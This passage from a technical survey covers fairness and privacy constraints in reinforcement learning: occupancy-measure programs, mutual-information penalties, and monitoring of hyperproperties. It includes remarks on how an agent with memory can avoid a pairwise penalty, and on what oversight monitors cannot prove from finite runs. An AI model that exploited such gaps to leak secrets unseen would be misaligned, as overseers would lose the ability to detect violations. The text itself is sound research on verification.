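- Keep λ non-negative and consistent with the equations for starting and arriving.
- For each group z, require (1/p_z) Σ λ(s, a)ρ(s, a) = c, where the sum covers only the states of people in group z.

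Both c and λ are variables in the program, so the last line requires the two groups to have the same average outcome without fixing its value in advance. Wen and colleagues prove that solving the program gives the best fair policy whenever one exists, if there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known.

Demographic parity can be written as a constraint on a cost that is positive for one group and negative for the other. This makes a distinction drawn by Jabbari and Wang (2026) in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* matter less here than it may seem. They separate fairness from the usual constrained problems because those cap a cost, while fairness equalises statistics across groups. If 80% of applicants belong to the majority, each loan to a majority applicant can be given a cost of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each loan to a minority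 applicant a cost of −1/0.2 = −5. The expected cost per applicant is then exactly the gap between the two groups' loan rates, and capping both this cost and its negative keeps the gap within a tolerance. Because the constraint applies only to the expected cost, the cost of a single loan does not show whether that loan was right or wrong.

The program works only if group membership stays fixed. Demographic parity, as Wen and colleagues define it, compares people by the group they started in, whereas λ records the group they belong to when the bank decides. The two agree if nobody changes group, which is usually true of race but not of disability. If some applicants become disabled, their later loans count towards the wrong group's sum, and p_z is no longer the right number to divide by. Storing each person's starting group in the state would fix this, but the policy could then base decisions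 on it, and forbidding that would make the program nonlinear.

### Fair policies that do not exist or must randomise

Without constraints, a Markov decision process always has a deterministic best policy, because a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. Wen and colleagues show that this can fail under demographic parity. In their example, majority members get 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, whatever the policy does. Minority members also get 0 at the first step, but the first action determines whether they get 0 or 2 at every later step. With γ = 1/2, the majority's discounted average is 1/2. A deterministic policy gives the minority an average of either 0 or 1, so a policy satisfies demographic parity only if it randomizes the first action to give each of these averages probability 1/2.

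If both actions lead to outcomes worth 0, the minority's average is 0 under every policy, so no fair policy exists. The parity equation defines a hyperplane, which can cross the polytope without touching a corner, as in the first case, or miss the polytope entirely, as in the second. A cap on expected cost can have the same effects, but in lending, randomising means that two identical applicants can get different decisions by lot.

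The loan model always has a fair policy, since ρ depends only on whether the bank lends. Lending to everyone with the same probability is fair, even if that probability is zero.

Wen and colleagues could not run the linear program directly on the loan model because α and β can take infinitely many values. Instead, they used a search method that samples many policies, favours those closest to parity until enough are within a tolerance of 0.10, then favours those with the highest reward. They fitted the starting distribution to American credit scores and chose several other parameters by hand.

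| How the bank chooses its policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores both race and fairness | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Imposes parity as if decisions did not change applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Imposes parity and models the changes | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Lends to everyone with the same probability | 10.00 | 0 |

Parity within the tolerance lowers the bank's reward by only about 0.3% here, but this figure depends on the parameters. Jabbari and Wang show that a fairness constraint can cause a far larger loss. They require the groups' mean credit scores to differ by at most α after the bank's decisions (their α is a tolerance, unrelated to the α in the loan model). In a single round of lending, the share of profit the bank must give up can approach 100% as α goes to zero, even if the two groups start with almost the same distribution of scores. Over many rounds, simple policies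 that invest in raising scores can close the gap at a low cost. Both results come from a stylised model that describes each applicant with one number.

### Which averages to equalise

Parity in the discounted total allows a lender to favour one group early and the other later. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead requires equal approval rates at every step. This constraint is still linear if λ has a separate entry for each step, with a pair of inequalities per step. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures the gap at each step and averages its absolute value, so that opposite gaps cannot cancel out. On this measure, a method designed for counterfactual fairness came closer to demographic parity than every other non-random method in two simulated environments.

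Song and colleagues extend parity to agents with several tasks, such as a recommender that should attract clicks and also keep users interested over the long term. They require the groups' expected returns to be close on every task. In one experiment, an agent swims in a river with seven positions, and the current differs between the two groups. The first task rewards reaching the right-hand end, and the second rewards passing the third position while swimming right. An earlier algorithm, trained to be fair on the first task, kept the gap between the groups' returns small on that task but substantially violated the constraint on the second, even though both tasks require swimming right. A designer therefore has to write a separate constraint for each task.

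Their algorithm is also meant to stay fair while it learns the transition probabilities. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimated gap and uses only policies that satisfy the constraint with the margin included. With high probability, it never violates the constraint during training, but it has to start from a policy already known to be fair. Deng and colleagues don't need such a policy, but they guarantee only that violations shrink as training continues.

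The choice of outcome is less obvious for language models than for loans. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) applies fairness constraints to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It compares groups by how the reward model ranks preferred answers over rejected ones. Its version of counterfactual fairness makes this comparison among people who share other attributes, such as age or education.

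*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) extends the Markov decision process to record individuals as well as groups, and tests this extension on hiring and fraud detection. It finds that satisfying a group constraint does not necessarily ensure that similar individuals receive similar treatment, or vice versa. Stakeholders can rarely say in advance how much performance they would give up for fairness, so the method computes several trade-offs for them to choose from.

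Equal opportunity is harder to write down than demographic parity because it compares only qualified applicants. In Deng and colleagues' model, people can become qualified or unqualified between steps, so earlier decisions affect how many qualified applicants each group has. Each group's approval rate among qualified applicants is then a ratio of two sums that both depend on the policy. Setting the two groups' ratios equal and clearing the fractions gives products of unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

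A lender may also not know who is qualified, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that checking equal opportunity among accepted applicants is uninformative, because the approval rate in that set is 100% for both groups. They use a model to predict the missing labels, but its errors can distort the measured gap between the groups.

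Suppose the lender wants to compare the true share of creditworthy people in the two groups. If it rejects half of one group, and the model overestimates by 10 percentage points the share of those rejected who are creditworthy, the lender's estimate for the whole group is 5 points too high. To guarantee a true gap of at most ω, Valdrighi and colleagues keep both the measured gap and the net error from such predictions below ω/2. In partly simulated environments, their algorithm performed about as well as an agent that could see all the labels.

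### Secrets and products of unknowns

Demographic parity compares averages over groups, but many privacy constraints compare the policy's behaviour in particular pairs of states. Let s and s′ be two states that differ only in a secret. A natural requirement, modelled on differential privacy, is

π(a | s) ≤ e^ε · π(a | s′) for every action a,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. With ε = 0, the policy must ignore the secret.

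This inequality is linear in π, but the expected reward is not, because the probability of reaching a later state is a product of action probabilities from earlier steps. Using λ instead of π makes the reward linear. The constraint then becomes

λ(s, a) · Σₐ′ λ(s′, a′) ≤ e^ε · λ(s′, a) · Σₐ′ λ(s, a′),

which has a product of two unknowns on each side. Such a constraint is called bilinear. Whichever description we choose, either the reward or the constraint is nonlinear. The problem disappears if the agent's actions cannot affect how often each state occurs, as in a one-off decision, because the two sums are then known constants.

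In *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, Müller and Montúfar (2022) obtain the same products for agents that cannot tell certain states apart. If such an agent has no memory, it must use the same action probabilities in all states that look alike to it, which is the requirement above with ε = 0. By their formula, hiding the secret adds 100 quadratic equations when there are two actions and 100 public situations, each with two possible secrets.

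The products matter because linear programming relies on the fact that the average of two permitted solutions is also permitted. Consider again an agent that publishes a bit a while a secret bit h must stay hidden. Suppose that whatever the agent publishes, the next secret equals it with probability 0.9. A policy that always publishes 0 has h = 0 in about 90% of steps over a long run, and one that always publishes 1 has h = 1 in about 90%. Neither policy uses the secret. The average of their occupancy measures is:

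| | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| h = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The policy corresponding to this table publishes h nine times out of ten. So a leaky policy lies halfway between two policies that ignore the secret.

Finding the best memoryless policy for an agent that cannot see the whole state is NP-hard in general, according to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Small cases are often still manageable. Müller and Montúfar applied a general-purpose solver to mazes with up to 199 states, in which the agent sees only the eight cells around it. The solver achieved rewards comparable to those of two other methods and was faster. Deng and colleagues used a commercial solver, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem, for applicants with five score levels over eight steps.

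Limits on mutual information are nonlinear too. In terms of λ(h, a), the frequency of each pair at a given step, the formula becomes

I(a; h) = Σ λ(h, a) log [λ(h, a) / (λ(h)λ(a))],

where λ(h) and λ(a) are the row and column totals. In the example above, it is zero for each of the constant policies but about 0.53 bits for their average. A reward has a fixed value for each state and action, whereas the logarithm here changes whenever the policy does. Cundy and Ermon therefore don't write the constraint as an ordinary cost, and train the agent with a penalty on mutual information instead.

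In another of Cundy and Ermon's examples, a virtual assistant does best by preparing early, like the scheduling agent that buys equipment for ill employees. The assistant connects its owner to websites through one of four servers. The fastest server depends on the owner's internet address, so always choosing it reveals the address. The assistant can instead use the first of its ten steps to buy a virtual private network. That step gives no reward, but afterwards every server gives a reward of 0.9. Buying the network and then always using the same server gives a total reward of 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 and reveals nothing about the address.

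### Hiding the sensitive variable

Leaving the sensitive variable out of the policy's inputs does not ensure demographic parity or low mutual information, because other inputs may be correlated with that variable, as postcode may be with ethnicity.

In the postcode example, suppose the town has two groups of equal size, and 80% of group 1 but 20% of group 0 live in the north. A lender that never sees anyone's group but approves every applicant from the south and no one else will approve 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 0. Someone who sees a single decision can then guess the applicant's group correctly 80% of the time.

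Such correlations can also develop later in a multi-step process, for example when an illness that at first did not show in an employee's record leads to absences.

Hiding race does not change the most profitable unconstrained policy in Wen and colleagues' loan model. That policy already ignores race, because the bank's estimate of repayment contains everything relevant to its profit. The policy still produced the gap of 0.42 in the table and a gap of 0.37 on equal opportunity. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) also describes removing sensitive attributes as largely ineffective, and assumes that the decision-making algorithm has access to them.

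A policy may need the sensitive variable to be fair. In Jabbari and Wang's single-round model, the most profitable policy lends to everyone above a certain score, with the same threshold for both groups. The best fair policy may need a different threshold for each group, and a lender cannot apply different thresholds without knowing which group each applicant belongs to.

Hiding a variable can also make the best policy harder to compute. In Deng and colleagues' program for demographic parity, the fairness constraint is linear, but a separate constraint is quadratic. It prevents the policy from using whether an applicant is qualified, which the lender cannot observe when it decides.

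## Why rewards on single trajectories fail, and what replaces them

Designers usually teach an agent to respect a limit by reducing its reward whenever it breaks the limit. This works for speeding because a single step is enough to tell whether the agent is speeding. No such penalty works for leaking a secret, even if the designer knows the environment perfectly and can set the penalties to any size.

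### Four policies and one reward

Take again the agent that receives a secret bit h and publishes a bit a. Let h be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let r(h, a) be any reward, and write J for a policy's expected reward. For the four deterministic policies:

- J(copy) = ½ [r(0,0) + r(1,1)]
- J(negate) = ½ [r(0,1) + r(1,0)]
- J(always 0) = ½ [r(0,0) + r(1,0)]
- J(always 1) = ½ [r(0,1) + r(1,1)]

Copy and negate together use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two constant policies. Therefore

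J(copy) + J(negate) = J(always 0) + J(always 1).

No threshold can have both constant policies above it and both leaking policies below it, because the right side would then be larger than the left, which is impossible.

| Reward | Copy | Negate | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if a differs from h | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 if a = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if h = 0 and a = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

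A designer who notices that the agent copies its secret might try the reward in the top row. Under that reward, the best policy is to output the opposite of h, and an outsider who knows the policy can work out h from its opposite as easily as from a copy.

The equation holds for any probability of h = 1, because the two policies in each pair take opposite actions under either secret. It also holds for costs, so no single cap on an expected cost can separate the leaking policies from the others. No reward can make the coin-tossing policy, which leaks nothing, better than both copy and negate, because its expected reward is always the average of J(copy) and J(negate).

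Making the reward depend on the whole history does not help here, although it can express some rules that a simpler reward cannot, such as "send no message after reading a file". The history of a run consists of h and a, and r(h, a) already depends on both. The reward would also need to depend on what the policy would have published under the other secret, which is not in the history of any run.

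Making the runs longer does not reliably get that fact into the history. Suppose each run has two rounds with a fresh secret in each, and the reward includes a penalty for publishing different bits when the two secrets differ. This penalizes an agent that copies the secret in both rounds. But an agent with a memory can copy the first secret and then publish the same bit again in the second round. It reveals the first secret completely and is never penalized, because its two outputs never differ.

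### What the general theorems assume

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked more generally which tasks a reward can express. One kind of task they consider is a set of acceptable policies, which a reward expresses if all the policies in the set earn the same and every other policy earns less. They prove that for some of these sets no such reward exists. In their example, an agent passes through two states with the same two actions in each, and an acceptable policy uses each action exactly once. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal, by nearly the same argument as above.

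Their theorem covers finite environments with a fixed discount factor, deterministic policies, and deterministic rewards that don't depend on earlier steps. It concerns only expected reward from the starting state, not how the agent learns. The condition on memory matters in their example because the agent visits both states in a single run, so a reward that depended on the first action could be higher for a different action in the second state. In the one-bit example, the two secrets occur in different runs, so the limit holds even for rewards with memory.

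Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. It solves a linear program that compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. For the one-bit example, the program would require the two constant policies to earn equal reward, and more than copy and negate, but the equation makes this impossible. The algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the environment and the number of acceptable policies.

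They ran the algorithm on random sets of policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Policies that ignore a secret are unlike one another in this sense, because if two of them act differently in one public situation, they must act differently in every state that differs from it only in the secret.

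*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes which sets of policies can be optimal. Each state must have a list of good actions, and the optimal policies are exactly those that always choose from these lists. So if two policies are optimal, any policy that takes each of its actions from one or the other is optimal too. If "always 0" and "always 1" are both optimal, then so is the policy that copies h, because it acts like the first when h = 0 and like the second when h = 1. The same happens in larger problems whenever two policies that ignore the secret act differently in a public situation compatible with two secrets.

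Most of Skalse and Abate's paper uses a stricter standard, under which a reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the others matters. By this standard, a single reward can't express "maximise reward, but keep a second reward above a threshold", except in degenerate cases. A cap on expected speeding fails this test too, but a designer can handle speeding with one reward and one cap, which is not enough for the one-bit example.

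Skalse and Abate also study what they call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do. One such task is to remain able to return to the starting state, whether or not the agent ever does. They prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in one known environment. In this example, someone who knows the environment can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalize it for entering them. But no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment.

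This theorem does not apply to privacy, although privacy also concerns things that did not happen. A modal task, as the paper defines it, depends on the environment's transition probabilities, while noninterference depends on what the policy itself would do if the secret were different. In the one-bit example, no suitable reward exists even though the designer knows the environment completely.

### Rewarding one chosen policy

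A designer can still use a reward to single out one non-leaking policy, but must give up on treating all of them equally. For example, a reward of 1 for publishing 0 makes "always 0" the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate show that this works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, by giving a reward of 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other.

To use this method, the designer must already know the best non-leaking policy, which the agent was supposed to find. Training must also reach the optimum. Suppose it stops at a policy that publishes 1 in a tenth of the runs with h = 1 and publishes 0 in all other runs. This policy earns 0.95 out of a possible 1, but anyone who sees it publish a 1 learns the secret. The coin-tossing policy, which leaks nothing, earns only 0.5.

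### Two caps and a moving price

A designer can also prevent leaks with two caps on expected cost. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the policy publishes 1 when h is 0 and when h is 1. Suppose publishing 1 has cost 2 when h = 1 and −2 when h = 0, and publishing 0 has cost 0. The expected cost is then p₁ − p₀, which is 1 for copy, −1 for negate, and 0 for both constant policies and the coin toss. Capping the expected cost at 0 rules out copy, and capping its negative at 0 rules out negate. Together the caps require p₀ = p₁, so they allow exactly the policies that leak nothing.

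This is the same method we used to express demographic parity as a pair of signed costs. According to Skalse and Abate, Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that caps on expected costs can specify some sets of policies that no reward can. Fixed costs are enough here because the agent's output doesn't affect the secret. When actions affect how often each secret occurs, the constraint contains products of unknowns, as in the previous section.

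Training methods often turn a cap into a price λ, and maximise reward minus λ times the cost. Suppose the agent earns 1 for publishing the true value of h. Its expected reward is ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀), so after paying the price it has

½ + (½ − λ)(p₁ − p₀).

The agent does best by copying h when λ is below ½ and by negating it when λ is above ½. At ½, all policies earn the same. No fixed λ singles out the policies that leak nothing, so the training method has to keep adjusting λ, raising it when p₁ is larger than p₀ and lowering it when p₁ is smaller. The penalty for publishing 1 when h = 1 then depends on how often the policy publishes 1 when h = 0.

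### Charging for what an observer learns

The mutual-information penalty of Cundy and Ermon also recomputes the charge as the policy changes. Their method maximises

E[total reward] − Σₜ λₜ I(aₜ; uₜ),

where λₜ is the price of revealing the sensitive state uₜ through the action aₜ. Since mutual information is an average of log [Pr(uₜ | aₜ) / Pr(uₜ)], this logarithm acts as the charge for a single decision.

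In the one-bit example, the trajectory "h=1, a=1" gets a penalty of 1 bit under the copying policy, because a = 1 raises the probability of h = 1 from 1/2 to 1. The penalty for the same trajectory is log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.85 bits, under a policy that publishes h nine times out of ten, and zero under a policy that always publishes 1.

To compute the charge exactly, one would have to know how likely each sensitive state is after each action. Cundy and Ermon estimate this with a second model, a discriminator, that learns alongside the policy:

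1. Run the current policy on a batch of episodes.
2. Train the discriminator to predict the sensitive state from the action.
3. For each decision, compare the probability that the discriminator gives to the true sensitive state with the probability of that state before anyone sees the action. The logarithm of the ratio is the charge.
4. Change the policy's parameters a little in the direction that increases reward minus the charges, and start again.

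Step 4 must account for all the agent's earlier actions, because they affect which states it tends to be in at time t, and the leak at time t depends on those states. Cundy and Ermon's gradient therefore gives earlier actions a share of the credit or blame. An action's share depends on how much more likely it made the transition that followed than the policy's average action would have. This allows an agent to learn that an early purchase prevents later leaks, but calculating the shares requires the environment's transition probabilities.

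If the transition probabilities are unknown, Cundy and Ermon instead penalise the total information that all the actions and non-sensitive states together reveal about all the sensitive states. The gradient of this total does not require the transition probabilities. The total is never smaller than I(aₜ; uₜ), so a low value guarantees that each action leaks little. But it also counts what the non-sensitive states reveal by themselves. If applicants' incomes already differ between groups when they first come to a bank, the penalty can be large however the bank decides.

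### What the penalty achieved

Cundy and Ermon tested the method on the virtual assistant that has to hide its owner's internet address. Without the penalty, the assistant's choices revealed 1.38 nats about the address (a nat is about 1.44 bits), almost all there was to reveal. With the penalty, the assistant learned to buy the virtual private network first, and the leak fell to 0.0047 nats.

They compared this with an earlier algorithm by Wang and Hegde that adds noise during learning for differential privacy. At its highest noise level, that algorithm's policy leaked 0.11 nats and earned a total reward of 7.5. The mutual-information method leaked 0.004 nats and earned 8.1. The comparison is not quite fair, because Wang and Hedge's algorithm is designed to protect the reward function, not the address. But it does show that adding noise to decisions is a poor substitute for planning ahead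 to make the secret irrelevant.

A second test exposed a weakness of the discriminator. An agent pushed a particle around a plane and tried to keep it near the centre while hiding one of its two coordinates. The discriminator assumed that the hidden coordinate followed a bell curve. Under that assumption the measured leak fell to zero, but a more flexible estimate showed it growing again late in the episode, when the coordinate's distribution was no longer bell-shaped. Training had removed only the leaks that the discriminator could measure. A better discriminator would help, but the penalty would still miss leaks that only a stronger observer than the simulated one could detect.

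In another experiment, the agent moved a delivery centre to follow a customer whose starting position depended on a secret bit. Cundy and Ermon penalised leaks heavily at the first step and not at all afterwards. The agent treated both kinds of customer alike at the first step, even though this lost reward, but its next action revealed a great deal about the secret. Penalising leaks over the whole trajectory avoids this problem in principle, but in a similar task it reduced the total leak only from about 0.45 to about 0.35.

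They also simulated food aid using census records of 5,304 households in Washington, D.C., with race as the sensitive variable. Without the penalty, the agent gave aid strictly to people below the poverty line. With it, the agent gave aid partly at random and its decisions no longer revealed anything about race, while the final distribution of incomes changed only moderately. Making decisions independent of race amounts to demographic parity, which can be criticized for ignoring real differences between groups, in this case in poverty. Cundy and Ermon advise anyone using this measure for fairness to consider its social effects carefully.

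### Hiding a secret from sensors

An observer may see a whole series of imperfect sensor readings instead of one action. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, train agents to keep a secret from such an observer, who also knows the agent's policy. The secret might be whether a robot ends its journey in a certain place. They measure opacity, the observer's difficulty in inferring the secret, by the conditional entropy

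H(Z | Y) = H(Z) − I(Z; Y),

where Z is the secret and Y is the full sequence of readings. This is the uncertainty that remains after the observer has seen everything. For a yes-or-no secret it lies between 0 and 1 bit.

Under an older definition, a system is opaque if every run with the secret looks the same to the observer as some run without it. Shi and colleagues object that two runs that look the same may have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so the observer can guess the secret with near certainty. Generalised noninterference has the same weakness.

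Raising H(Z | Y) can differ from lowering mutual information when the robot's policy also affects H(Z), as it does if the secret is where the robot ends up. A robot that always avoids the secret place reveals nothing through the sensors, but an observer who knows its policy has no uncertainty to begin with, so its opacity is zero.

The conditional entropy in this setting can't be written as a sum of fixed per-step rewards, because the information in one reading depends on the others. If a reading at step 3 has already revealed the secret, another revealing reading at step 5 leaks nothing more. Shi and colleagues therefore work with the probabilities of whole sequences. For each possible reading, they define a matrix whose entries are the probabilities of producing that reading in one state and then moving to another. Multiplying the matrices for a sequence of readings, and applying the product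 to the distribution of starting states, gives the probability of the sequence. The transition probabilities in each matrix depend on the policy's parameters, so they can calculate how a small change in the policy would change the entropy.

The number of possible sequences can be very large. Shi and colleagues' main test, with six possible readings and 12 steps, has more than two billion, so they estimate the change from a random sample. The robot must also earn a minimum reward, so the algorithm penalizes any shortfall and increases the penalty for as long as the shortfall lasts. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the algorithm converges to a policy that earns the minimum reward and that no small change can improve, though a very different policy may still be better.

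Their smallest example shows another difference between opacity and reward. An agent starts in a place without sensors. At each of two steps it can stay put or leave, and if it leaves, it moves at random to one of two rooms and stays there. Each room has a sensor that goes off half the time at each step, and the secret is whether the agent ends up in the first room. The best plan is to wait for one step and then leave, which gives the sensor only one chance to go off and leaves the observer with 0.5 bits of uncertainty. An agent without memory can't follow this plan, because it must leave with the same probability at both steps, and by Shi and colleagues' formula it can achieve at most about 0.41 bits. With an ordinary discounted reward, by contrast, an agent that sees the full state never needs memory to act optimally.

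In the main test, a robot moved around a grid with five sensors, each of which missed it 30% of the time. The trained policy left the observer with 0.888 of a possible 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the robot had ended in a secret cell. Hiding which of three cells the robot had started from was harder, and the observer was left with 1.01 of a possible 1.58 bits. The robot had to pass through areas the sensors covered to reach its goal.

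In a smaller example, the secret was the agent's progress towards a goal written in temporal logic. An observer who made the best possible guess was wrong 38% of the time. Shi and colleagues compared this with a standard method that simply makes the agent's actions more random, under which the observer was wrong only about 20% of the time. The standard method ignores what the sensors can detect, so much of its randomness is wasted.

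### Average leakage and the worst case

Conditional entropy, like mutual information, is an average, so a complete loss of privacy for a few people may barely change either. If one employee in a thousand has a certain illness, and a scheduling policy gives a particular shift to exactly those employees, the mutual information between illness and shift is only about 0.011 bits, which is of the same order as the leak that remained in Cundy and Ermon's server test. A worst-case bound would rule out this policy for any finite ε.

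A limit on the worst case also limits the average. If no action is more than e^ε times as likely under one secret as under another, the mutual information is at most ε nats. But the worst case depends on the rarest secrets, which a batch of training episodes may not contain, so a penalty estimated from such batches is better suited to limiting the average.

### Scoring trajectories in pairs

Instead of a charge that changes with the policy, a designer can keep the charges fixed and apply them to pairs of trajectories. In the one-bit example, run the same policy twice, independently, and look at both results. Charge 1 if the secrets differ and the outputs differ too. If the secrets are the same and the outputs still differ, pay 1 back, since that difference can only come from the policy's own randomness. When h is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected charge is

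½ (p₁ − p₀)².

This is ½ for copy and for negate, 0.32 for the policy that publishes h nine times out of ten, and 0 for the constant policies and the coin toss. It is zero exactly when the policy leaks nothing, which no reward on single trajectories could achieve. But the two runs must be separate, because an agent that could remember the first run during the second could avoid the penalty by repeating its earlier output, as in the two-round example.

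*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) automates the scoring of several trajectories at once. The designer writes a formula in HyperLTL, a logic that can refer to more than one trajectory, and the method turns the formula into a reward. In one example, set in a wildfire on a grid, a firefighter has to put out all the fires and a medic has to reach all the victims. The two must stay less than three cells apart, and the medic may not enter a burning cell before the firefighter has put out the fire there.

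Separate rewards for each of these events can work badly. With 50 points for putting out a fire, 10 for a rescue and −100 for breaking either rule, the firefighter takes the route that suits it best, and the medic has to pace back and forth to stay within range. Hsu and colleagues write the task differently: for every route of the firefighter there must be a route of the medic such that all the conditions hold. Their method then has three stages:

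1. It replaces "there must be a route of the medic" with a function that takes the firefighter's route and returns one for the medic. Logicians call this step Skolemization. The agents can then learn the function in the same way as a policy.
2. It lines up the trajectories, so that each step of the combined trajectory contains the corresponding step of both, and gives the result a number that says how comfortably it satisfies the formula or how badly it fails. For the rule that the distance stay below 3, a distance of 1 scores 2 and a distance of 4 scores −1. A rule that must always hold gets its lowest score over time, and a goal that must be reached eventually gets its highest. When several conditions must hold together, the lowest score counts.
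3. It gives this number to a standard learning algorithm as the reward.

On a grid of nine cells, the medic trained with HYPRL reached all the victims in 144 steps on average, compared with 787 under the best of several rewards that Hsu and colleagues designed by hand. On a grid of 25 cells, agents trained with the hand-made reward ran out of time before completing the rescue, while those trained with HYPRL finished in about 8,058 steps. The firefighter's task on that grid took about 60 steps with either method. In another test, two agents collected treasure under a time limit. With one of the learning algorithms, HYPRL raised the treasure collected per step from 0.12 to 1.12.

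They also compared HYPRL with a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. Two agents had to reach their goals on four maps without colliding, and all three methods used the same underlying learning algorithm. The table gives averages after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | Steps: no addition | Steps: shield | Steps: HYPRL | Collisions: no addition | Collisions: shield | Collisions: HYPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
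| ISR | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

HYPRL needed the fewest steps on three of the maps, but on two of those it had more collisions than the unmodified algorithm. The figures vary a lot between runs. The shield prevented every collision. A score only gives the agent an incentive to satisfy the formula, and the agent may still do better overall by accepting an occasional violation.

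All these tests concern coordination between agents, as do those of HyPOLE, the 2026 method that also trains teams of agents on HyperLTL formulas. Neither method has been shown to work for privacy or fairness, and both would need some changes to apply there. HYPRL learns a separate policy for each trajectory in the formula, one for the firefighter and one for the medic, but noninterference compares two runs of the same policy. The designer would therefore have to make a single policy produce both runs.

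The requirement "any two runs with the same public inputs have the same outputs" is easy to write in HyperLTL, but it is a form of observational determinism, so it penalises harmless randomness. The pair score above avoids this by comparing how often outputs differ. A HyperLTL formula can't make that comparison because it contains no probabilities.

HYPRL also replaces "for all trajectories" with a probability, because it maximises the chance that a sampled set of trajectories satisfies the formula. If a policy leaks the secret only when the secret has a value that occurs once in a thousand runs, about 99.8% of sampled pairs show no leak, and the policy would score almost as well as one that leaks nothing.

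## What a monitor can learn by comparing trajectories

Any of these training methods can leave a policy that still leaks information, so an overseer may want to keep watching the agent after deployment with a monitor. This is a program that reads the agent's trajectories as they unfold and reports that a requirement is violated or satisfied once it has proof. For some requirements, the monitor can never prove either, however long it runs.

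### When a finite observation is enough

At any moment, a monitor has seen finitely many trajectories, each of finite length. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) points out that this observation can grow both when the agent continues a run and when it starts a new one. An observation proves a violation if the requirement fails however the observation grows, and it proves satisfaction if the requirement holds however the observation grows. A requirement is monitorable if every observation can grow into one that proves violation or satisfaction.

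A speed limit is monitorable because a single speeding trajectory proves a violation, although no observation proves satisfaction.

A monitor needs two trajectories to show that an agent violates observational determinism. The agent in the one-bit example has no public input, so observational determinism requires every run to publish the same bit. The trajectories "h=0, a=0" and "h=1, a=1" publish different bits, so together they prove a violation.

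Suppose the monitor has seen a thousand runs, some with each secret, and all of them published 0. The next run may still publish 1. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues prove in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) that no finite observation can show that a system meets a requirement on all pairs of trajectories, unless every system meets that requirement.

An overseer who also knows that the agent is deterministic needs to see only two runs, one with h=0 and one with h=1. If the agent publishes 0 in both, that proves it always publishes 0. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) uses the same reasoning for deterministic programs with finitely many inputs. An agent that reads ordinary text has far too many possible inputs to try them all.

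Generalised noninterference is harder to monitor, because a monitor that only watches can never prove that a matching trajectory won't appear later. In the one-bit example, the monitor can report that the policy satisfies the property once it has seen all four possible trajectories, which soon happens under the coin-tossing policy.

Even that verdict depends on the secret h being a single bit. If h can be any whole number, the next run may use a new secret, which will have appeared with only one of the two outputs, so the monitor can't prove satisfaction either. Stucki and colleagues show that the same problem affects a large class of requirements of the form "for every trajectory there is another that matches it at every step". It arises whenever a trajectory can't always serve as its own match and no single step rules out every possible match.

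A monitor that can't see a system's internal states may not be able to tell whether two runs passed through the same state. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) describes a server that, after receiving a query, must not be in a state where both answering it and allocating more memory are possible. A monitor might see the server receive a query and answer it in one run, then receive a query and allocate memory in another. These runs prove a violation only if receiving a query always leads to the same state. Otherwise, the server may have been in a different state each time.

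For differential privacy and demographic parity, which concern probabilities, a monitor can only draw conclusions from statistical samples.

### Storing, comparing and discarding

A speed monitor can forget each trajectory after checking it, but a monitor for observational determinism needs old trajectories to compare with new ones. Finkbeiner and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Translate the requirement into an automaton that reads two trajectories side by side and detects when they break it.
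2. When a new trajectory begins, start a copy of the automaton for each stored trajectory.
3. At every step of the new trajectory, advance all the copies. If one detects a violation, report the two trajectories as evidence.
4. When the trajectory ends, store it if it could help to expose a future violation, and discard any stored trajectory that it makes redundant.

A monitor that discards nothing has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare among n trajectories, or 499,500 pairs for a thousand trajectories. Ten times as many trajectories form about a hundred times as many pairs.

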